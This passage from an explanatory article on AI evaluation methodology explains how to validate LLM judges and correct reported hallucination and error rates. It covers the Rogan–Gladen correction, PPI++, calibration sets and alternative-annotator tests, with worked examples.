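To check the automatic labels, two of the researchers independently labelled 300 claims, 50 from each version of the model, without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. They agreed on 78 per cent of the claims (kappa 0.50), and both judged that 24 of the 300 were not claims at all. Where the two agreed, their label matched VeriScore's for 97 per cent of the claims it had accepted but only 65 per cent of those it had rejected.

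The published precision is therefore probably too low. If those rates held for every claim, an answer with 40 accepted claims and 60 rejected ones would have about 60 supported claims, so its precision would be 60 per cent instead of 40. But the rates come only from claims that both people agreed on, which are probably clearer than the rest, so they may not hold for the others. The filter for irrelevant claims also removed many relevant ones. Of the claims it kept, 99 per cent were relevant, but only 55 per cent of those it removed were irrelevant, so the true effect of irrelevant claims is smaller than it appears in the table.

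### What to state beside the score

On the day it launched GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lowered the hallucination rate in its announcement from 4.2 to 2 per cent within a few hours. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) found the change in archived copies of the page. OpenAI also lowered the rate for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2 to 9.4 per cent, so Astra's advantage grew from about threefold to nearly fivefold. The company said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the models' performance. Readers can judge such a correction only if they know how the company calculated both versions.

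Amatya and colleagues recommend publishing claim counts and abstention rates together with scores that take relevance into account. Their results and the other studies suggest a fuller list:

- the number of prompts, and how many the model declined or answered without making a claim
- the average number of claims per answer, divided into supported, contradicted and undecided, with irrelevant claims counted separately
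- the value of K, the reason for choosing it, and the score at one other value
- the penalty for a wrong answer, and whether the prompt mentioned it
- the source of the evidence and the date of the search
- the versions of the extractor and the judge, and how much the score changed when they ran again
- whether the score is an average over answers or over all claims.

The score also depends on whether precision is calculated over all claims or averaged across answers. In Amatya and colleagues' study, the untrained model made 27.6 claims per biography, of which 12.0 had support. Its precision was 43 per cent over all claims but averaged 35 per cent across individual answers. The judge's version matters too, even for a well-established test. When Artificial Analysis (2026) updated the grading of several tests in August, including AA-Omniscience, scores rose slightly although the models had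 not changed. If evaluators also publish the verdict on each claim, readers can recalculate the score with a different K or penalty.

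## Validating the judge and correcting for its errors

A judge that rejects good claims or misses bad ones will report the wrong error rate, and running it on more answers won't fix that. To find out how far off the rate is, people label a sample of the claims the judge has marked, called the calibration set. This set gives the judge's sensitivity (the share of bad claims it flags) and specificity (the share of good claims it passes). The evaluator can then correct the reported rate and state how uncertain the result is.

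### Drawing and labelling a calibration set

The calibration set should contain no claims that the evaluator used to write or adjust the judge's prompt, because the judge will do unusually well on those. Raters should again work without seeing the judge's verdicts, and it helps to have two of them. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) had two people label 80 test conversations with an ordering chatbot without seeing any automated scores. One found defects in 15 conversations and the other in 9, with 8 in common. In seven of the eight conversations they disagreed on, one of them had missed a real defect. A single rater would have labeled some of those conversations free of defects, and a judge that flagged them would have seemed to raise false alarms.

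The simplest way to choose claims is to sample them at random from the answers under test. The sample then has the same mix of subjects and errors as the full set, but it may contain too few bad claims to estimate the judge's sensitivity precisely. If the judge flags eight of ten bad claims, the 95 per cent interval for its sensitivity runs from 49 to 94 per cent, compared with 71 to 87 per cent if it flags 80 of 100.

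An evaluator who already has a pool of human-labelled claims can run the judge on extra bad claims from it. This is safe because sensitivity depends only on the bad claims and specificity only on the good ones. Choosing claims by the judge's verdict is riskier. For example, if the judge flags 400 of 2,000 claims and people label 100 of the flagged claims and 100 of the others, flagged claims make up half of the labelled sample but only a fifth of all the claims.

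| | Judge flagged | Judge passed |
|---|---|---|
| All claims | 400 | 1,600 |
| Claims that people labelled | 100 | 100 |
| Bad claims among those | 57 | 4 |
| Estimated bad claims in the whole group | 228 | 64 |

The judge flagged 57 of the 61 bad claims in the labelled sample, which suggests a sensitivity of 93 per cent. However, each labelled claim that the judge passed represents 16 claims in the full set, while each one it flagged represents four. With those weights, the judge flagged 228 of 292 bad claims, or 78 per cent. Weighting also raises specificity from 69 to 90 per cent. The weighted counts give an estimate of the true rate of bad claims, 292 in 2,000 or 14.6 per cent, without further correction.

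Amatya and colleagues audited 300 claims and reported separate figures for those the judge had accepted and those it had rejected. Figures like these are not sensitivity and specificity, so putting them into the correction formula below will give the wrong answer.

### Judges that agree and judges that are right

Judges are reliable if they give the same verdicts, and valid if those verdicts are right. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* They gave GPT-5.4 the facts of 22 freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights and had it assess whether the state had violated the applicant's rights. Three senior law students and three automated judges then rated from 1 to 5 how thoroughly each assessment dealt with the four steps of the legal test, using the Court's own reasoning as the standard.

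The automated judges agreed with one another far more than the students did (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 against 0.09), but each judge's ratings correlated only weakly with the students' average, at 0.16 to 0.33. The students found the model's reasoning poorest on whether the restriction was necessary in a democratic society, while the judges, for two of the three prompts tested, gave their lowest marks to the step on whether the restriction had a legitimate aim. Higher agreement between judges means that the ratings depend less on which judge is used, but it doesn't show that the ratings are right.

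The study is weaker evidence that the judges were wrong. The students were within one point of each other on 87 per cent of the ratings, and their alpha was low partly because nearly all their ratings were 4s and 5s. Because the ratings varied so little, and partly by chance, even an excellent judge might not correlate strongly with their average. Students and judges also ranked the three prompts in the same order. The evidence, from only 22 cases, supports using these judges to choose between prompts but not to decide whether a particular assessment deserves a 3 or a 4.

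### From the reported rate to the true rate

When a judge flags a claim, either the claim is bad and the judge caught it, or the claim is good and the judge raised a false alarm. So, on average:

reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Here the "true rate" is the share of claims that careful human raters would call bad. Multiplying out the right-hand side and collecting the terms gives:

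reported rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

The evaluator can then solve for the true rate:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which dates from 1978 and originally adjusted disease rates for errors in screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to automated judges. (They count correct answers instead of errors, so they use "sensitivity" for what is specificity here.)

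If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 flags 20 per cent of a model's claims as bad, the corrected rate is (0.20 − 0.10) / 0.70, or 14.3 per cent. At that rate, 143 of every 1,000 claims are bad. The judge would flag about 114 of them and 86 of the 857 good claims, for a total of 200, matching the 20 per cent it flagged. Good claims are so much more common than bad ones that a 10 per cent false-alarm rate produces 43 per cent of the flags.

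With these values, the same judge overstates the error rate when the true rate is below a third and understates it when the true rate is above a third. It therefore makes good models look worse than they are and bad models look better.

Small changes in the error rates have large effects:

| | Reported rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 20% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 14.3% |
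| Model 1, if specificity is lower | 20% | 0.80 | 0.82 | 3.2% |
| Model 1, if specificity is higher | 20% | 0.80 | 0.98 | 23.1% |
| Model 2 | 18% | 0.60 | 0.95 | 23.6% |

The range from 0.82 to 0.98 is about what an evaluator would get if the judge passed 90 per cent of 54 good claims. With so few good claims in the calibration set, Model 1's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 23 per cent.

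Model 2 has a lower reported rate of bad claims than Model 1 but a higher corrected rate, because the judge misses 40 per cent of Model 2's bad claims and only 20 per cent of Model 1's, perhaps because Model 2's mistakes are subtler. But if the judge's specificity for Model 1 is 0.98, the corrected rates are almost equal, so the evaluator needs more labels before concluding that Model 1 is better.

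### How wide the interval is

Lee and colleagues give an interval that allows for chance in both the judged claims and the calibration set. Let r be the reported rate, t the corrected rate, n the number of claims judged, b and g the numbers of bad and good claims in the calibration set, and Se and Sp the sensitivity and specificity. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

V = [r(1 − r)/n + t² × Se(1 − Se)/b + (1 − t)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/g] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

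and the 95 per cent interval is t ± 1.96√V. The published version also makes small adjustments for small samples, such as adding one right and one wrong verdict to the counts behind both Se and Sp. In 10,000 simulated evaluations, the adjusted interval contained the true rate about 95 per cent of the time. An interval drawn around the uncorrected rate almost never did, except at the few true rates where the judge's errors happened to cancel out.

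Suppose the judge marks 2,000 of Model 1's claims and the calibration set has 100 bad and 100 good ones. The interval is 14.3 per cent plus or minus 7.8 points. Judging more claims would hardly narrow the interval, because about 85 per cent of the variance comes from uncertainty about specificity. That share is so high because a small error in specificity applies to the large number of good claims.

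It is better to label more good claims than bad ones in this case. Lee and colleagues suggest a pilot with about ten of each to get rough values of Se and Sp, then this ratio for the full calibration set:

g / b ≈ (1/r − 1) × √[(1 − Sp) / (1 − Se)]

For Model 1, this gives about 2.8 good claims for every bad one, or 148 good and 52 bad out of 200, which narrows the interval to ±6.8 points. A plain random sample of 200, with about 29 bad claims, would do about as well here, at ±6.7 points. Including extra bad claims helps more when errors are common, or when the evaluator wants to estimate the sensitivity itself.

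Lee and colleagues also describe a case where about 200 labels bring the full width of the interval below 10 points. The corrected share of correct answers in that case is zero, which cuts off the lower half of the interval, so most evaluations will need more labels to reach the same width.

### When the judge reports no errors

This kind of correction cannot recover errors from a judge that never reports any. Zhang and colleagues describe such a case in the automated check of an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In a batch of 100 conversations, the check reported no failures, while a human reviewer confirmed 23 defects. In another batch of test conversations, it caught two of the nine recurring problems that human review found. Pooling several batches, Zhang and colleagues estimate that the check caught about 18 per cent of recurring problems.

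When the reported defect rate is zero, the numerator of the Rogan–Gladen formula becomes specificity − 1, so the corrected rate is zero or negative however many defects there are. The catalogue study got impossible negative rates for films in a similar way. Estimating the true rate requires people to review conversations that the judge has passed.

When the reported rate is above zero, low sensitivity makes the correction large. If the judge catches 20 per cent of defects and reports a rate of 10 per cent, the true rate is 50 per cent with perfect specificity and 33 per cent with a specificity of 0.95. Zhang and colleagues offer calculations like these only as illustrations. They did not measure specificity, and they measured sensitivity on recurring problems rather than single conversations. Sensitivity, specificity and the reported rate must all refer to the same unit, whether a claim,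 an answer or a conversation.

The language model inside the check had detected many of the defects. In 220 conversations it wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, 114 of which concerned the contents of the cart or the confirmation of the order. But its rubric covered only the customer's intent, the brand's tone of voice and personalisation, so it recorded 113 of the 114 as problems of tone. The program that issued the final verdict did not use the rubric, and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule. The one-in-five figure therefore measures the whole system, and is weak evidence of how well language models recognise errors. An evaluator should calibrate the verdict that goes into the published rate, because the model's useful comments may not affect that verdict.

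Sensitivity also varied with the type of error. The check was better at catching faults visible in a single reply, such as a made-up statistic, than faults that depend on several messages. In one test of the latter, a customer mentions a dairy allergy and then confirms an earlier order. A calibration set with mostly simple faults would make this judge look much more sensitive than it is in long conversations.

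### PPI++, which starts from the human labels

The Rogan–Gladen correction starts from the judge's rate and adjusts it. PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference, starts from the human labels and uses the judge to make them more precise. It needs a calibration set drawn at random from the answers under test:

estimate = human rate in the calibration set + λ × (judge's rate on the other claims − judge's rate in the calibration set)

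Suppose people find 16 per cent of 200 random claims bad. The judge flags 22 per cent of the same 200 but 20 per cent of the other 2,000. The sample probably contains slightly more bad claims than the rest by chance, so the human figure should come down a little. With λ = 0.5, it comes down by half the difference between the judge's two rates, to 16 + 0.5 × (20 − 22) = 15 per cent.

λ is the weight given to the judge, chosen to minimise the variance of the estimate. A judge no better than guessing gets a weight near zero, so the estimate stays close to the rate from the human labels. In the Rogan–Gladen formula, by contrast, such a judge makes the denominator close to zero, so the result can take almost any value.

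For Model 1, with 200 random labels and 2,000 other claims, the standard formulas give these 95 per cent margins:

| Method | Margin around 14.3% |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±4.8 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±6.7 points |
| PPI++ | ±3.9 points |

The Rogan–Gladen correction would give the evaluator a less precise estimate than using the human labels alone. PPI++ would give a more precise one, and the evaluator would need about 300 human labels to match its precision without the judge.

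Lee and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and work out when their method beats human labels alone. If the judge labels an unlimited number of claims and its sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9, the method does better only when the true rate is between 17 and 83 per cent. If both are below about 0.85, it never does better. They tested seven judges on human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. None was accurate enough for the method to beat human labels alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier test.

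Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that for verdicts with two options, PPI++ with the best λ is more precise than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. They also compared the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using human labels for a tenth of the votes. The 90 per cent intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen, which makes the latter almost useless. The judges were poor (their sensitivity and specificity added up to between 1.14 and 1.46, where guessing gives 1), so the gap would be smaller with better judges.

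PPI++ is the better choice when the calibration set is a random sample of the answers under test. It can be biased if the calibration set comes from elsewhere or has a different share of bad claims. Lee and colleagues simulated this by varying the share of correct answers in the calibration set from 25 to 75 per cent while keeping it at 50 per cent in the test set. Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased because the judge's sensitivity and specificity were the same in both sets.

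### Reusing a calibration set for another model

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how measuring a judge's error rates once and applying them to every new model can produce misleading comparisons. The Rogan–Gladen formula divides by Youden's J, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. If an evaluator uses the same sensitivity and specificity for two models, the correction divides the gap between their reported rates by J. This can't reverse the ranking as long as J is positive, and if the judge has ranked the models wrongly, the correction makes the mistake look bigger.

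Fiedler compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style test with known answers. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's when Mistral Large was the judge, in percentage points, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets.

| | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Judge, uncorrected | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
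| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration set | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, a set for each model | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, a set for each model | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind Qwen, with an interval far from zero. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's, so it was little better than guessing on Gemma's. Using a separate calibration set for each model removed the false certainty, but the Rogan–Gladen interval then covered almost every possible result. PPI++ correctly ranked Gemma first but overestimated its lead.

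Before sharing a calibration set between models, the evaluator should label some answers from each model and compare the values of J. If the interval for the difference excludes zero, each model should have its own set. An interval that includes zero does not guarantee that sharing is safe. In mathematics, the interval ran from −0.25 to +0.02, yet the shared correction still produced a clear winner between two almost equal models, because even a small difference in J can create a false lead when models are that close.

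An evaluator who changes the judge can keep the human labels and only has to run the new judge on the same calibration set. Changing the model is harder because PPI++ generally requires new labels for it. Fiedler's results show that a judge's published sensitivity, measured on another model's answers, is not enough to correct a comparison. The results come from two small models and questions with known answers, so they don't show how often reusing a published sensitivity would fail with long answers from stronger models.

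### Can the judge replace a human rater?

An evaluator may want to know whether to hire another rater or use the judge instead. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test for this decision:

1. At least three people and the judge label the same 50 to 100 items.
2. The evaluator sets aside one person's labels. For each item, the evaluator compares how well the judge agrees with the remaining people and how well the person set aside agrees with them.
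3. The evaluator calculates the share of items on which the judge did at least as well as that person, and the share on which the person did at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both shares.
4. A paired t-test checks whether the judge's share is higher than the person's share minus a margin. The margin allows for the lower cost of the judge, and Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowd workers.
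5. The evaluator repeats this for each person and applies the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which limits the proportion of false wins when someone runs several related tests.
6. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

Suppose that on 100 claims the judge agrees better with the other raters on 8, the person set aside agrees better on 12, and they tie on 80. Counting ties for both, their shares are 88 and 92 per cent. With 100 claims, the judge's 4-point deficit is significantly smaller than the 20-point margin used for experts, but not significantly smaller than the 10-point margin used for crowd workers. The same labels would therefore make the judge win if the person were an expert and lose if the person were a crowd worker. The margin is larger for experts because they cost more, so a pass against experts doesn't mean that the judge has expert ability.

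Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. Results also varied by criterion within a dataset. In SummEval, a collection of rated summaries, most models passed on coherence and relevance but failed on fluency and on consistency, which covers agreement with the source text. The models were from 2024, such as GPT-4o, so these failures are weak evidence about current ones. The differences between criteria still show why an evaluator should run the test separately for each one.

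The basic test has a serious weakness when errors are rare. Suppose three raters all flag the same 5 of 100 claims, and each also flags one claim that the others pass. A judge that never flags anything does worse than the rater set aside on 5 claims, better on 1, and ties on 94. With a margin of 0.1, it wins against all three raters. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version of the test for unbalanced labels. An evaluator should also check the judge's sensitivity, which is zero in this example.

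Passing the test justifies using the judge in place of one more rater of the same kind for the same task. It doesn't show that the error rate the judge reports is accurate. A judge can match a typical rater and still be stricter than the group as a whole, so the evaluator still has to correct that rate.

### When the raters labelled different items

The alternative annotator test requires the same people to label every item, but large projects often give each item to a different group of raters. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) describes an extension that needs at least three human labels per item but doesn't use the raters' identities.

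The program draws a random sample of items, allowing repeats, and picks three human labels for each. It calculates Krippendorff's alpha for this all-human panel, replaces one human label per item with the judge's, and calculates alpha again. It repeats this several hundred times. The judge passes if, in at least about 95 per cent of the repetitions, alpha falls by less than the margin, which is a tenth of the human disagreement (1 − alpha). For example, if the human panel's alpha is 0.60, the margin is 0.04, and the mixed panel's alpha has to stay above 0.56.

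Because alpha corrects for chance agreement, the judge that never flags anything would fail this test. In the example with 100 claims, alpha would fall from 0.82 to about 0.39, a drop far larger than the margin of about 0.02.

Omar and colleagues ran the test on 201 combinations of judge and dataset, covering 18 models and material that included text, images and sound. The judge passed in 71 combinations with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and in 95 when each judge used its best prompt. Every judge passed the test for sentiment in restaurant reviews, but none passed it for persuasiveness. About 100 items were often enough for the test.

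One image dataset also had known answers. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average human rater, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence that passing tracks accuracy on simple, clear tasks. Most open-ended tasks have no known answers to check against.

The result means little if the raters barely agree. When human alpha is near zero, replacing a label with a random one doesn't lower it, and in simulations a judge that guessed began to pass once alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Even then, a pass shows only that the judge preserves what the raters have in common. If most raters read a criterion one way and a minority read it another way, a judge that follows the majority can pass while contradicting the minority every time.

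### When several labels are defensible

All of these methods assume that each item has one right label, or at least that the raters' labels approximate a shared view. But for a novel that takes place half in Lisbon and half in Angola, both "meets the requirement" and "does not" may be reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, show that forcing raters to choose a single label can lead an evaluator to select the wrong judge.

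Suppose 80 of 100 claims are clear and 20 are ambiguous, meaning either verdict is defensible, and human raters always choose "supported" for the ambiguous ones. Judge A makes ten mistakes on the clear claims and chooses "supported" for the ambiguous ones. Judge B makes no mistakes on the clear claims but chooses "unsupported" for the ambiguous ones. Judge A agrees with the raters on 90 per cent of claims and judge B on 80 per cent. The usual validation would therefore select A, even though ten of its verdicts are wrong and all of B's are defensible.

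The remedy is to ask raters for a response set, meaning every label they consider reasonable. On a yes-or-no question, raters can give the same information by choosing "maybe" when both answers are reasonable. The judge should have the same options. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, judges selected with one rating per item and a "maybe" option were as good as those selected with three forced yes-or-no ratings per item. Collecting several ratings per item also helped, because a single rating can't show that people disagree.

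They then tested five judges on online comments that people had rated for toxicity. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest on the usual measure, agreement with the majority label, but it made the same decisions as people on 55 per cent of comments, 34 per cent worse than Mistral Small, which did so on 84 per cent. But the dataset contained only forced choices, so the researchers had to assume how often raters who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". They got the 34 per cent figure by assuming 30 per cent of the time. When they assumed 20 per cent or less, the best judge also scored highest on the usual measure.

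The loss from forced choices thus depends on how much real ambiguity there is, which an evaluator can measure by collecting response sets for a small sample. If raters find 8 per cent of claims clearly unsupported and another 6 per cent open to either label, the error rate is between 8 and 14 per cent, depending on how the evaluator treats the ambiguous claims. More labels would make both figures more precise, but closing the gap between them requires a clearer criterion.
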